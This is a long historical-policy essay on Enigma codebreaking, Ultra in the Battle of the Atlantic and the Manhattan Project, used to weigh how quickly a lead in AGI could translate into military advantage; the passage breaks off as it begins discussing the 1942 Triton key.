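# Bletchley Park, Pacific codebreaking and the Manhattan Project: wartime advantage from technical teams, and what it implies for AGI

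## The claim and the questions that test it

During the Second World War the Allies gained large advantages from a few technical groups. At Bletchley Park, a country estate north-west of London, British codebreakers read much of the secret radio traffic of Germany and its partners, including German messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. American codebreakers in Hawaii and Washington, with British and Australian partners, read a good part of Japan's secret traffic. The Manhattan Project, which the US Army ran with British and Canadian help, built the atomic bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The armed forces that used these results kept most of their existing organization.

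People thinking about AI now look to these episodes for guidance. Ord (2022) treats the bomb as one of the best-studied cases of people setting out to build a technology that changes human affairs, in *Lessons from the development of the atomic bomb*. Defense.info's *From Bletchley Park to the AI Age* uses the codebreaking contest to examine today's competition. Some Americans have called for a new Manhattan Project to build AGI.

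### What the claim is

The strongest form of the claim is that a technical group can give existing forces a strategic advantage without any force transformation. A strategic advantage is a gain large enough to change the course or length of a war, or a state's bargaining power; winning one engagement doesn't count. Force transformation means reorganizing armed forces around a new technology, with new types of unit, new doctrine (the official teaching on how to fight) and new budgets.

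Any new capability also needs integration, the more modest work of fitting it into existing units, equipment, training, doctrine and command. All the wartime cases involved some of this work. An intercepted order is useless until someone the admiral trusts shows it to him, and a bomb needs an aircraft that can carry it. The strong claim, however, is that nobody has to rebuild the force first.

The claim is about what "can" happen, so one clear case is enough to establish it. But three cases that people remember because they succeeded don't show that it happens often.

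### Why it matters for AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most cognitive work at least as well as people. Definitions differ in detail, but *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) notes that most describe a system that performs a wide range of valuable tasks at or beyond human level, with some autonomy.

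Mitre (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, told a US Senate subcommittee that AGI could change the military balance in two ways. One is a sudden "wonder weapon", such as a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's computer defences that a first cyber strike leaves the enemy unable to strike back. The other is a systemic shift, in which AGI spreads through many armed forces and alters basic conditions of fighting, such as whether hiding is easier than finding. Whoever got there first would benefit most from a wonder weapon, while whoever adopted AGI best would benefit most from a systemic shift. Mitre told the senators that, in past military innovation, the ability to adopt has mattered more than being first to a breakthrough.

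The value of a lead in AGI therefore depends on how long a military takes to benefit from it. If a military must spend fifteen years reorganizing before AGI helps it much, a country that reaches AGI one year ahead of its rival gains very little, because the rival will have its own system long before either has finished reorganizing. But if some applications help immediately, a one-year lead could decide a war.

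People disagree sharply about which of these is closer to the truth. The AI company Anthropic wrote in *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, that a state whose model reaches a new level in targeting, swarm coordination or the discovery of software flaws can "put it onto the field in weeks, not years". The political scientist Jeffrey Ding replied within about two weeks, in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He pointed out that the paper supported "weeks" with a discussion of development cycles in the Ukraine war, and he argued that technologies as general as AI have historically taken decades to change armed forces. If AI takes ten years or more to have a significant effect on national power, he wrote, the policy debate looks different. For instance, American limits on chip exports to China give the US a lead in the short run but may push China to build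 its own chip industry in the long run, and the long-run effect would then matter more.

Two bodies of theory support the expectation of a slow payoff. Both are more compatible with the wartime cases than a summary would suggest, although the cases look like exceptions at first.

### Adoption capacity

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, developed adoption capacity theory to explain why some military innovations spread quickly and others hardly at all. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's summary of his book *The Diffusion of Military Power*, a state adopting an innovation must be able to buy or build the technology and absorb any changes it requires in recruiting, training or operations. Horowitz calls these requirements "financial intensity" and "organizational capital", as quoted in a Strategic Studies Quarterly review. Their levels affect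 how fast and how far an innovation spreads, and therefore how it affects international politics.

His standard example, retold in Horowitz (2018), *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, is the aircraft carrier. The Royal Navy invented the carrier in 1918. It was also the best in the world at using battleships, and its leaders saw the carrier mainly as a way to launch spotter aircraft for them. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in battleships, realized that a carrier was a mobile airfield that could strike on its own. Carrier warfare was hard to copy even after this was known. The Soviet Union tried to adopt it for decades and failed.

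Horowitz expects some innovations to be adopted faster than others. He contrasts the carrier with Project Maven, an American programme to analyse drone video with algorithms. He argues that Maven was comparatively easy to adopt because it threatened no high-status job and left the services operating much as before. Sending decrypted messages to a commander who already reads intelligence reports looks much like Maven. The claim is therefore compatible with his theory, which implies that an innovation should help sooner if it causes less disruption.

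But a technology that one military can adopt easily is usually easy for its rivals to adopt too, and Horowitz expects the advantage of being first to shrink as a technology spreads faster. For a gain to come quickly and also last, something else must hold the rivals back. He names high unit cost and a lack of commercial use as two such barriers, and the atomic bomb had both. Codebreaking depended much more on secrecy. A navy that doesn't know its messages are being read has no reason to copy the codebreakers' methods or fix its own codes.

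### Diffusion

Ding distinguishes inventing a technology from diffusing it, which means spreading it into wide use. In his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that technological leadership depends less on breakthroughs than on a country's ability to diffuse them. He discusses the book in Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race?* (2025).

In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) applied the same thinking to armed forces. They studied general-purpose technologies, of which electricity is the model case. These technologies keep improving, have uses almost everywhere, and deliver their full benefit only after other technologies and working methods have changed around them. The first industrial dynamos date from the 1870s, but electricity's full effect on manufacturing productivity didn't appear until the 1920s. Factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for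 an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came once they gave each machine its own motor and changed the layout of the factory.

Ding and Dafoe find a similar delay in military electrification, which spread to searchlights, telephones, gun control and submarine propulsion over several decades. Being early did not guarantee a benefit. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904, but its electrical industry was too weak for it to take full advantage of electrification, and Britain benefited much more.

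The atomic bomb is hardly evidence against this theory. Ding and Dafoe class nuclear fission as a narrow technology, with a limited set of military uses even if the consequences are complicated, so they never predicted that it would be delayed by decades. For the same reason, the bomb's rapid development is relevant to AGI only if AGI can produce something comparably narrow and decisive.

Codebreaking is a harder case for Ding and Dafoe, who hold that a technology's most consequential effects come late. They mention cracking enemy encryption as one of the more revolutionary military uses of computers, but it is only one use among a great many. A technology might take fifty years to change an army as a whole, while one of its uses gives an advantage within the first few. If one early use was enough to change the course of a war, their generalization needs a large exception.

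Cyber operations are the usual candidate for this kind of early AGI use. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, thinks people overrate the first-mover advantage from AGI in general, but calls cyber the most plausible area for AGI to outperform humans by a wide margin. He adds that AGI would have no reliable way to reach a computer that isn't connected to a network.

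Ding allows that AI might break the old pattern if it speeds up its own development. Against this, he cites an experiment at OpenAI in which three engineers built a software product without writing any code by hand. For a time they spent every Friday cleaning up poor AI output, and they had to redefine the engineer's job. He argues that if three people needed that much adjustment, a whole military will need far more. That seems right for a whole military, but it is less clear for a small technical section that can change its habits in a few weeks and pass its results to forces that change very little. The wartime cases are supposed to illustrate this second arrangement.

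### Codes, ciphers and radio

A code replaces words or phrases with groups of letters or digits from a codebook. The sender looks up "convoy" and writes, say, 41273, and the receiver looks up 41273 in an identical book. A cipher transforms letters or digits by a rule and a key. One simple cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of three, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN. The enemy may well know the rule, but the key, here the number three, is secret. The key is the setting that determines how the cipher transforms a message, and it is changed at intervals.

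An alphabet shift has only 25 usable keys, and anyone can try them all in a few minutes. A good cipher machine has so many that trying them all by hand is hopeless, and if the users change the key every day, finding yesterday's key doesn't let anyone read today's messages. Armed forces also combined the two methods. A clerk would first encode a message and then add digits from a secret table to each group without carrying, so that 41273 plus 58914 went out as 99187.

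A decrypt is the readable text that codebreakers recover from an enemy message. When the enemy uses a code book, codebreakers have to work out the meaning of each code group, often over months, and the early decrypts are full of gaps. Finding one key to a cipher machine whose workings they understand can let them read all the messages sent with that key.

Codebreakers also need messages to work on, and radio supplied them. An eavesdropper has to reach a telegraph wire to tap it, but anyone within range who tunes a receiver to the right frequency can write down a radio message without the sender knowing. Ships, submarines and aircraft can't trail a cable, so a commander who wanted to direct them from a distance had to transmit. Even an unreadable message can reveal the transmitter's location, because two listening stations can each take a bearing on the signal, and the transmitter lies where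 the bearings cross.

This was familiar by 1939. Ding and Dafoe describe how ships in the First World War could hardly function without wireless, and how British radio intelligence broke German ciphers and tracked German communications at sea. They quote an assessment that radio intelligence was the most important single factor in defeating German submarines in that war.

Codebreakers benefited from their opponent's diffusion of technology as well as their own side's, which neither theory quite covers. The enemy had done the slow work of building radio into the daily running of its fleet.

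### Five questions

The wartime record supports the claim to the extent that it gives favourable answers to five questions.

1. How large was the core team, and how large was the organization it needed? The core team is the people who produced the decisive technical result, as distinct from the larger body that put it to use. Popular accounts dwell on the core team. If a dozen people find a method, and thousands more must intercept, type, translate and build machines before it yields anything, the dozen are a poor guide to what a state has to pay for.

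2. What new units, equipment or doctrine did the forces need? Integration shades into transformation, and a case counts for less the further along that scale it falls. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in *AI and International Security*, that the effect of AI on the military depends mostly on assimilation. A feast, as he put it, is no use to someone whose jaw is wired shut.

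3. How long passed between the technical result and the military effect? The choice of starting point can tilt the answer. A clock that starts at the final breakthrough leaves out years of research, and one that starts at the first scientific paper charges the military for delays that had nothing to do with it. The setting matters too. All of these cases reached their decisive stage in a total war, and Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, judges that a total war with a peer would lower most of the barriers that slow military AI today.

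4. How much of the effect depended on forces already in being? A decrypt sinks nothing. If its value came from the destroyers and aircraft that acted on it, then a technical lead multiplies existing strength, and a weak state that reached AGI first would gain much less than a strong one. Weisiger makes a related point about land battles: a perfect intelligence might find the cheapest way through a prepared defence, and the cheapest way would still cost a great deal.

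5. How long did the advantage last, and what ended it? In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, Danzig called the first-mover advantage in AI cyber operations "significant but perishable". Sceptics of a decisive AI lead point out, in Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, that the American nuclear monopoly lasted just four years. Rivals can copy an advantage, or counter it, as both sides in Ukraine have countered drones with jamming and netting. Secrecy can delay that, and Pruet and colleagues suggest that work inside a small data centre might uncover an adversary's secrets while remaining almost impossible to see from outside. But four years is longer than many wars, and an advantage that perishes may have done its work by then.

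## Breaking Enigma, 1932 to 1941

Enigma was a battery-powered cipher machine about the size of a portable typewriter. The German navy adopted it in 1926, the army in 1928 and the air force in 1935. Copeland writes in *Enigma* that it was their main protection for military communications when war broke out. By then, three Polish mathematicians had been reading Enigma messages, with interruptions, for more than six years. Bletchley Park took over their results in 1939 and built a large organization on them, but British commanders got little benefit from the decrypts until the spring of 1941.

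### How the machine worked

The operator pressed a letter on the keyboard and one of 26 lamps lit up to show the cipher letter. An assistant wrote it down, and a radio operator sent the finished message in Morse code. Between the key and the lamp, the current took this path:

1. It passed through the plugboard, where short leads swapped letters in pairs. If a lead joined Q and Y, the Q key acted like Y. A letter without a lead went through unchanged.
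2. It passed through three rotors. Each was a disc with 26 contacts on either side and a fixed tangle of wires between them, so that a current entering at one letter left at another.
3. It reached the reflector, which joined its contacts in pairs and sent the current back through the three rotors by a different route.
4. It passed through the plugboard again and lit a lamp.

Each key press also moved the right-hand rotor one place. After 26 presses a notch moved the middle rotor, and the left-hand rotor moved even more slowly. An operator who pressed O eight times would therefore see a string of different letters.

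The reflector made the machine reversible. If O enciphered to Q at some setting, then Q enciphered to O, so the recipient could set up an identical machine, type in the cipher text and read off the message. But the current couldn't return along the wire it had come in on, so no letter could encipher to itself.

Both operators needed the same key. By the start of the war, most German machines came with five rotors, of which the operator used three, and from 1941 the standard number of plugboard leads was ten. The number of settings follows from three choices:

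- Rotor order: 5 × 4 × 3 = 60.
- Starting positions of the three rotors: 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576.
- Plugboard: 26! / (6! × 10! × 2¹⁰) = 150,738,274,937,250 ways to pick twenty letters and join them in pairs.

These multiply to 158,962,555,217,826,360,000, or about 1.6 × 10²⁰. Someone testing a million settings a second would need about five million years to try them all. *The Cryptographic Mathematics of Enigma* (Miller, 2019) includes another factor of 676 for the adjustable rings that carried the notches, for a total of about 10²³.

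Nearly all of this comes from the plugboard. Without it, about a million combinations of rotor order and position remain, few enough for a machine or a card index to handle. The Polish and British methods both relied on features of the messages that the plugboard didn't affect.

### Rejewski's attack

At the end of 1928, Poland's Cipher Bureau set up a cryptology course in Poznań for mathematics students who knew German. In September 1932 it permanently hired three of them, Marian Rejewski, Henryk Zygalski and Jerzy Różycki. That autumn it gave Rejewski his own room, a commercial Enigma with no plugboard, and several dozen intercepted messages a day. His later paper *How Polish Mathematicians Deciphered the Enigma* describes what he did with them.

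He began with a flaw in the German procedure. Each operator chose three letters as the starting position for his message. To tell the recipient what they were, he set his rotors to a position that everyone used that day, typed the three letters twice in case of bad reception, and sent the six resulting cipher letters at the head of the message. The first and fourth cipher letters therefore stood for the same hidden letter, as did the second and fifth, and the third and sixth.

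Suppose three messages begin *dmq vbn*, *von puy* and *puc fmg*. The first links *d*, its first letter, to *v*, its fourth. In the same way, the second links *v* to *p*, and the third links *p* to *f*. With about sixty messages from one day, Rejewski could follow such chains until they closed, sorting the whole alphabet into cycles. In his example, the first and fourth letters gave two cycles of ten letters, two of two and two of one. He proved that cycles of equal length always come in pairs. The plugboard changed which letters were in a cycle but not the cycle's length. He then guessed that some operators would lazily choose settings such as *aaa*, which let him work out how the machine had scrambled the alphabet at each of the six places.

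Next he needed the wiring of the rotors. He wrote S for the plugboard, H for the fixed wiring between plugboard and rotors, N for the right-hand rotor, Q for everything beyond it, and P for a shift of one letter, which represents the rotor's movement. The first of the six scramblings is then

A = S H P N P⁻¹ Q P N⁻¹ P⁻¹ H⁻¹ S⁻¹

The formula describes the current's path in through the plugboard and the right-hand rotor, through the rest of the machine and back out. The formula for the second scrambling has P² in place of P, and so on up to P⁶ for the sixth. This gave Rejewski six equations with four unknowns, and he wasn't sure that anyone could solve them.

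On 9 December 1932 his superiors handed him documents that Gustave Bertrand, a French intelligence officer, had obtained from a German spy known as Asche. They included the daily keys for September and October, which gave him S. He assumed that H matched the wiring of the commercial machine, whose contacts followed the order of the keyboard. This was wrong, and the bureau came close to dropping the project again. Around the new year he guessed that the Germans had used alphabetical order instead, and the first test worked.

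With S and H known, he could combine neighbouring equations so that Q dropped out. This left a series of known permutations with the same pattern of cycles, and a single relabelling of the alphabet, N P N⁻¹, turned each one into the next. He found the relabelling by lining up the cycles, and from it he got the rotor's wiring. The Germans changed the rotor order every quarter, and September and October fell in different quarters, so the same method gave him the wiring of a second rotor. He could then work out the third rotor and the reflector fairly easily.

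Rejewski did the whole job alone in a little over four months. He called the spy's material the decisive factor. He knew of another method that would have worked in theory, but it was slow and imperfect, and he doubted that his chief would have had the patience for it.

### What the Poles handed over

For several years the operation was small. A Warsaw factory built copies of the military Enigma, the three mathematicians found the daily keys, and five or six clerks deciphered the messages. A two-week count early in 1938 showed that the bureau was reading about 75 per cent of the Enigma messages it intercepted.

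German mistakes helped a great deal. Until October 1936 the Germans used only six plugboard leads, which left fourteen letters unchanged, and Rejewski's first method for finding daily keys relied on those letters. Using ten leads from the start would have defeated that method, according to *enigma design flaws*.

German changes to Enigma also kept making Polish methods obsolete. The team spent more than a year compiling a card index of cycle lengths for all 105,456 rotor settings, which let them find a day's key in ten to twenty minutes. The Germans changed the reflector in November 1937, just as the index was ready, and the team had to compile it again. In September 1938 the Germans stopped using a common starting position for the day, which made the index useless for military traffic. Within a few weeks the Poles had two replacements. Rejewski's *bomba* was a machine that drove several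 sets of rotors through every position. Zygalski's perforated sheets were stacked, and a hole that showed through every sheet marked a possible setting.

Then, in December 1938, the Germans issued two more rotors, and the number of possible rotor orders rose from six to sixty. The Poles worked out the new wiring almost at once, because the Nazi Party's security service had started using the new rotors while still following the old procedure. But they now needed 58 more sets of 26 sheets, with about a thousand holes to cut in each sheet by razor blade, and 54 more machines. They couldn't produce these, and from then on they could read military messages only about one time in ten. The mathematicians had solved the problem and didn't have the labour or the factories to use the solution. (It follows that Poland's quick defeat in September 1939 says little about the value of reading Enigma, because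 by then the Poles had lost most of the army traffic.)

In late July 1939 the Poles invited French and British codebreakers to a meeting near Warsaw, told them everything and gave each country a copy of the machine. The leading British expert on Enigma, Dillwyn Knox, first asked how the entry wiring was connected. Rejewski concluded that the British had been stuck on this all along.

The official British history estimated that the Polish gift saved about eight months, based on when the first British machine would otherwise have arrived. Gordon Welchman, a Cambridge mathematician who joined Bletchley in September 1939, called this "utter nonsense". In *From Polish Bomba to British Bombe*, Welchman (1986) argued that without the Polish results, British codebreakers would have gone on thinking Enigma hopeless unless someone captured a machine. Nobody would have paid for new equipment or recruited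 the people who later kept the work going. He had a stake in this, since he had done much of the recruiting, but his argument is persuasive. The Poles had proved that the problem could be solved, and the British needed that proof before they would commit money and staff.

### The bombe

The British had the resources to finish the sheets, and a full set was ready in January 1940. That month Bletchley and the three Poles, who had escaped to France, each broke some of the first wartime keys. Up to June the two groups broke 126 daily keys, of which Welchman credits 105 to Bletchley and 21 to the Poles.

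In mid-May 1940 the Germans stopped enciphering the starting position twice, which made the sheets useless. For several months Bletchley managed with tricks that exploited careless operators. One trick was to assume that an operator sending his first message of the day had left the rotors close to where he had just set them. Since around August 1939, Alan Turing had been developing the bombe, a machine that didn't depend on double encipherment.

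The bombe needed a crib, a guessed piece of plain text. The best worked example is the one that Turing (1999), in *Turing's Treatise on Enigma*, used to instruct his colleagues during the war. The guess is that a message begins KEINE ZUSAETZE, "no additions". The codebreaker writes it under the cipher text:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
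| Cipher text | D | A | E | D | A | Q | O | Z | S | I | Q | M | M |
| Crib | K | E | I | N | E | Z | U | S | A | E | T | Z | E |

No column contains the same letter twice, so this alignment is possible. If the codebreaker slides the crib one place to the right, its second letter, E, falls under the E at position 3. Enigma can't turn E into E, so that alignment must be wrong. With a thirteen-letter crib, this test rules out a wrong alignment about two times in five.

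The next step is to find the loops. E and I are paired at positions 3 and 10, and E and A at positions 2 and 5. A longer loop runs from E to M to Z to S to A and back to E, through positions 13, 12, 8, 9 and 5. The operators wired up the bombe from a diagram of these links, called a menu.

A loop lets the codebreaker test rotor positions without knowing the full plugboard arrangement. The codebreaker doesn't know which letter E pairs with on the plugboard, but it is the same letter throughout the message. At position 3, that unknown letter enters the rotors and I's plugboard partner comes out. At position 10, I's partner enters and E's partner has to come out. The codebreaker therefore needs to test only 26 guesses for E's partner at each rotor position, rather than some 150 trillion plugboard arrangements.

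Suppose the rotors are in the correct position and the guess is that E pairs with X. In Turing's example, the rotors at position 3 turn X into H, so I must pair with H. At position 10 they turn H into I, so E must pair with I. But E can't pair with both X and I, so the guess is wrong. If the guess is that E pairs with L, position 3 gives S and position 10 turns S back into L. The other loops also lead back to L, so L remains possible.

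The bombe did this electrically. It contained many sets of rotors, wired together in the pattern of the menu and turning in step. In the developed version, current entered at one guess for E and flowed to every other value that guess implied. At a wrong rotor position, the current normally reached all 26 possible values for E, which meant that they all led to contradictions, and the machine moved on. If the current did not reach all 26, the machine stopped and the staff tested that position by hand.

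Welchman contributed the diagonal board. Plugboard pairs work both ways, so if E pairs with M, then M pairs with E. The board had a terminal for each possible pairing, and wires joined each terminal to the one for the reverse pairing. A deduction about E could now start a new chain of deductions about M, even if no loop in the menu connected them that way.

Turing's figures show how much this helped. One rotor order has 17,576 positions, each with 26 guesses for E, which makes 26⁴ combinations. By chance, one combination in 26 passes each loop. Three loops therefore leave about 26 false answers per rotor order, or some 1,560 over all sixty orders. The main part of this menu links eight letters, and for eight letters the diagonal board cuts the false answers to 8.7 per cent of that number. This leaves about two per order, or some 140 in all. Turing considered more than five per order hardly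 workable, so the thirteen-letter crib would have been nearly useless without Welchman's board. (These figures assume that the middle rotor stays still for all thirteen letters, which happens a little more than half the time.)

Harold Keen of the British Tabulating Machine Company turned the design into working machines. The first bombe probably arrived in August 1940, though Welchman doubted the bombes were much use before September. Rejewski believed the British had reworked his *bomba*. Welchman replied that they had taken only the idea of driving a bank of rotors automatically through every position, and that the loops and the diagonal board were new.

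One bombe wasn't enough. Turing mentions 25 minutes as a plausible running time for one rotor order. At that rate, one bombe would take 25 hours to try all sixty, and the Germans changed the key every day.

### Naval Enigma and the captures at sea

The German navy used the same basic machine more carefully. Its operators chose three rotors from a box of eight, which gives 8 × 7 × 6 = 336 possible orders. A single bombe, taking 25 minutes per order, would need almost six days to try them all.

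The navy also protected its starting positions much better, and Turing cites its system as the obvious example of a good one. As well as typing the position into the machine, naval operators disguised it with printed tables that replaced pairs of letters with other pairs. Without the tables, the codebreakers couldn't get from one solved message to the starting positions of all the others sent that day. They were also short of cribs, because good cribs come from reading earlier messages.

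Mathematics alone was too slow to overcome this, so the Royal Navy set out to capture the documents. A boarding party took key tables from the armed trawler *Krebs* off Norway in March 1941. In May, other boarding parties seized papers from the weather ship *München* and the submarine U-110. From the beginning of June, Bletchley was reading naval Enigma with little delay. The resulting series of naval decrypts reached about 324,000 by January 1945, according to Campbell's *An Update on the Interpretation of the Ultra Documentation*.

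The best-known technical success of the war at sea therefore depended on sailors boarding enemy ships. It also depended on earlier work against the German army and air force, whose success, according to Welchman, had won support for building the bombes.

### From a small staff to thousands

About thirty people, many of them university academics, gathered at Bletchley in the days after war broke out. According to History Today's *The Enigma of Ultra*, the staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to nearly 7,000 by the start of 1944. Copeland gives almost 9,000 for 1945. These totals include staff who didn't work on Enigma, but leave out the workers at the factory that built the bombes and most of the people who intercepted the messages.

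The expansion began before the work had produced much. In the autumn of 1939 Welchman noticed that one daily key would open every message on a network, and that Britain was already intercepting hundreds of messages a day. He drew up a plan to link interception, sorting, key-breaking, decoding and intelligence analysis, and Edward Travis, the deputy head, got it approved. Codebreakers in a wooden building called Hut 6 worked on army and air force Enigma, and intelligence staff in Hut 3 handled their decrypts. The codebreakers in Hut 8 worked on naval Enigma.

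Interception took skill because German transmitters drifted off frequency, and listeners had to retune constantly to follow a station. Experienced listeners could recognize individual German operators by their habits. The first main station was at Chatham. In 1941 the army's listeners moved from there to Beaumanor in Leicestershire, which had room for larger aerials, and the air force opened a big station at Chicksands, near Bletchley. Teleprinters sent the opening of each message to Hut 6 immediately, while motorcycle couriers brought the full texts. Hut 6 could then choose its targets and telephone the stations to say which networks mattered that day.

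Welchman claimed that Ultra, the Allied name for intelligence from Enigma and other high-grade enemy ciphers, might never have developed if this build-up had started any later. His evidence is the crisis of May 1940, when Hut 6 lost its main method but was breaking keys again within a week because it already had enough trained people. Some of the details may be wrong. Campbell points out that Welchman had to write his memoir, *The Hut Six Story*, from memory because the files were still secret, and Welchman later corrected several of its errors.

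By August 1941 Bletchley had eight to twelve bombes. Britain built more than 200 during the war, according to Carter's *The Turing Bombe*, and the US Navy ran its own in Washington from 1943. Bletchley was deciphering about 39,000 Enigma messages a month by 1942, and Carter puts the peak at about 4,000 a day.

Fewer than ten people, including the three Poles, produced the decisive ideas, but putting those ideas to use took a much larger organization. A state with only those people would have been in Poland's position in 1939, able to break the cipher in principle but unable to read most of the traffic. Still, even 9,000 people were few compared with armed forces of several million, and almost none of them came from existing fighting units.

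### The unused decrypts of 1940

Bletchley broke the Enigma key that the Germans used for their invasion of Norway in April 1940, and it was regularly reading German air force messages during the fall of France. The decrypts didn't help the Allies in either campaign. Harry Hinsley worked at Bletchley and later led the official history of British wartime intelligence. In his lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992), he said that there were plenty of decrypts, but that Britain couldn't put them to practical use "for lack of communications security procedures and expertise".

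A headquarters in the field needed a secure way to receive decrypts, because a careless signal could have revealed to the Germans that someone was reading Enigma. It also needed people who could interpret the decrypts. A message might mention an unknown unit or an abbreviation nobody could explain, and staff learned to interpret these by filing thousands of messages. Hut 3 started its index of the German air force, which later became enormously important, in early 1941, and it still fitted into a shoebox that May.

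Hinsley also rejected claims that Ultra had helped in the Battle of Britain or against the threat of invasion. Welchman remembered that decrypts in September and October 1940 had shown Hitler giving up his invasion plans. Both accounts can be true if the news was accurate but did not affect what British forces did. At Bletchley, however, Welchman used the evidence that the war was moving towards the Balkans and Africa to argue for more staff and more listening stations.

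The remedy was to have small Special Liaison Units take Ultra to commanders in the field and protect its secrecy there. Frederick Winterbotham, an air intelligence officer, had proposed this early in 1940, but choosing and training suitable officers and getting the system working well took much longer. At first the intelligence staffs in London also received decrypts disguised as reports from an agent called Boniface. This protected the secret but probably made the material easier to doubt. The Americans set up a similar network of liaison officers after visiting Bletchley. Field commanders valued these officers nearly everywhere except, apparently, at Douglas MacArthur's headquarters in the Pacific.

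The liaison units were new but small, and the headquarters they were attached to otherwise worked as before. Integrating Ultra therefore involved no force transformation, yet it still took time. More than a year passed between the breaking of the first wartime keys in January 1940 and Ultra's first contribution to a British success. Hinsley's first examples are the defeat of the Italians in North Africa in February 1941, where lower-grade codes mattered more than Ultra, and the naval battle of Matapan at the end of March. Welchman dated the heyday of army and air force Ultra to the autumn of 1942. By then it was reaching commanders in a satisfactory way, and the Allies were strong enough to act on it.

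The navy had less to build because, as Campbell notes, the Admiralty was itself an operational headquarters, unlike the War Office and the Air Ministry. Its intelligence centre in London could receive a decrypt about waiting submarines, and staff in the same building could order a convoy to change course.

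## What decrypts changed in the Atlantic and North Africa, 1941 to 1943

The Admiralty could quickly turn decrypts into orders, which became valuable in June 1941, when captured key tables let Bletchley read naval Enigma with little delay. Britain depended on merchant ships for food, fuel and weapons, and German submarines, or U-boats, were sinking them in large numbers. Decrypts helped mainly through evasive routing, in which the Admiralty steered convoys around U-boats whose positions it knew or could infer.

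### From decrypt to convoy order

Evasive routing worked because Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, controlled them closely by radio from shore. One U-boat could watch only a small patch of ocean, so he strung groups of them, called "wolfpacks", in lines across the routes he expected convoys to take. The U-boat that sighted a convoy followed it and sent regular reports, and the others closed in to attack together.

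Each step of a U-boat's patrol required a radio message. *Ultra in the Atlantic* (Bray, 1994), an edition of a secret history that the US Navy wrote at the end of the war, calls the system "operational bookkeeping by radio". A U-boat reported when it had cleared the Bay of Biscay or the northern passages. It then received a point to steer for and, later, a place in a patrol line. It had to radio for permission to depart from its orders, and it included its remaining fuel in every message.

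Decrypts of these messages went to the Submarine Tracking Room in the Admiralty's intelligence centre. Rodger Winn, a London barrister whom childhood polio had kept out of the armed forces, headed the room for most of the war. According to HistoryNet, he joined as a civilian volunteer and later replaced his naval boss. His staff combined the decrypts with radio bearings and sightings to plot the U-boats, and the Admiralty's routing staff moved the convoys.

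The slow convoy SC 48 is an example of how a decrypt could change a convoy's route. Jürgen Rohwer, a naval historian who had served in the German navy, reconstructed its voyage in *Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977). On 6 October 1941 Dönitz's headquarters ordered some U-boats coming from Norway to head for a point south-east of Greenland. SC 48 left Canadian waters on the 8th, and that night Bletchley decrypted the order. The point was exactly on the convoy's route. On the 9th the Admiralty recommended a turn to the south, and Washington, which controlled convoys in the western Atlantic, agreed. The escort commander had his new course the next morning.

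On the 10th the German headquarters sent three U-boats to one square of the chart and four more to a point beside it. Bletchley read these orders on the 12th, and the Tracking Room concluded that a patrol line was forming across the convoy's path. Washington ordered another turn two hours after the Admiralty recommended it. By the 14th the convoy seemed safe, but early on the 15th U-553 ran into it by chance while heading to a position assigned a few hours before. The U-boat torpedoed two ships and called in others, which sank seven more over the next two nights. They also hit the American destroyer *Kearny*, causing the first American deaths of the Battle of the Atlantic.

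The Tracking Room's plot was still useful after the evasion failed. It showed no U-boats ahead of another convoy, ON 24, so Washington could safely disperse that convoy and send its five destroyers to help SC 48.

Even a current decrypt left much to guesswork. From November 1941 the Germans disguised the chart references in their messages with a further code, which sometimes took days to solve. Convoys kept radio silence, and a gale could put one fifty miles or more from where London thought it was. Patrick Beesly, who had been Winn's deputy, judged that intelligence more than 48 hours old was usually useful only as background.

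### The fall in sinkings in 1941

Hinsley gives the figures usually cited for the effect of evasive routing. U-boats sank 282,000 tons of shipping a month in the four months to the end of June 1941, and averaged 120,000 tons a month from July to December. He reports a calculation that Ultra saved about 1.5 million tons, or some 350 ships, in that half-year.

The recorded fall of 162,000 tons a month comes to just under a million tons over six months, which is only part of this estimate. The rest allows for the growing number of U-boats at sea, and implies that without Ultra they would have sunk about 370,000 tons a month. The allowance is reasonable, because the number of U-boats at sea doubled while the tonnage they sank fell sharply. *Start of Wolf Packs*, a chapter of an American report on the anti-submarine war, puts the average number at sea in the Atlantic at about 18 in April and 36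 in August.

But in the same months, convoys also began to have escorts for the whole crossing, and the Allies based escorts and aircraft in Iceland. Germany was also short of experienced U-boat commanders, according to the American report. Many of the ships that U-boats sank were not in convoy, so rerouting convoys could not have saved them directly. Over the whole war, U-boats sank only 272 of the 43,526 ships that sailed in transatlantic convoys, according to Clay Blair's count as repeated by the Naval Historical Society of Australia.

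Germany also moved 21 U-boats, a third of its operational fleet, from the Atlantic to the Mediterranean. Hinsley credits Ultra for this, because Germany was responding to shipping losses in the Mediterranean that Ultra had helped to cause. He may be right, but this effect is separate from evasive routing. The move also makes the most striking monthly figure, the 62,000 tons sunk in November, weaker evidence, because the U-boats had temporarily left the North Atlantic by then. Hinsley's statement that the Allies won the victory of late 1941 "entirely on the basis of Ultra" therefore seems too strong.

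### Ten months without the U-boat key

At the start of February 1942, Dönitz's Atlantic U-boats began to use a separate key, Triton, which Bletchley couldn't read until December. This is close to a natural experiment, because the Allies lost the decrypts suddenly, for a reason unrelated to the strength of their escorts, and later got them back.

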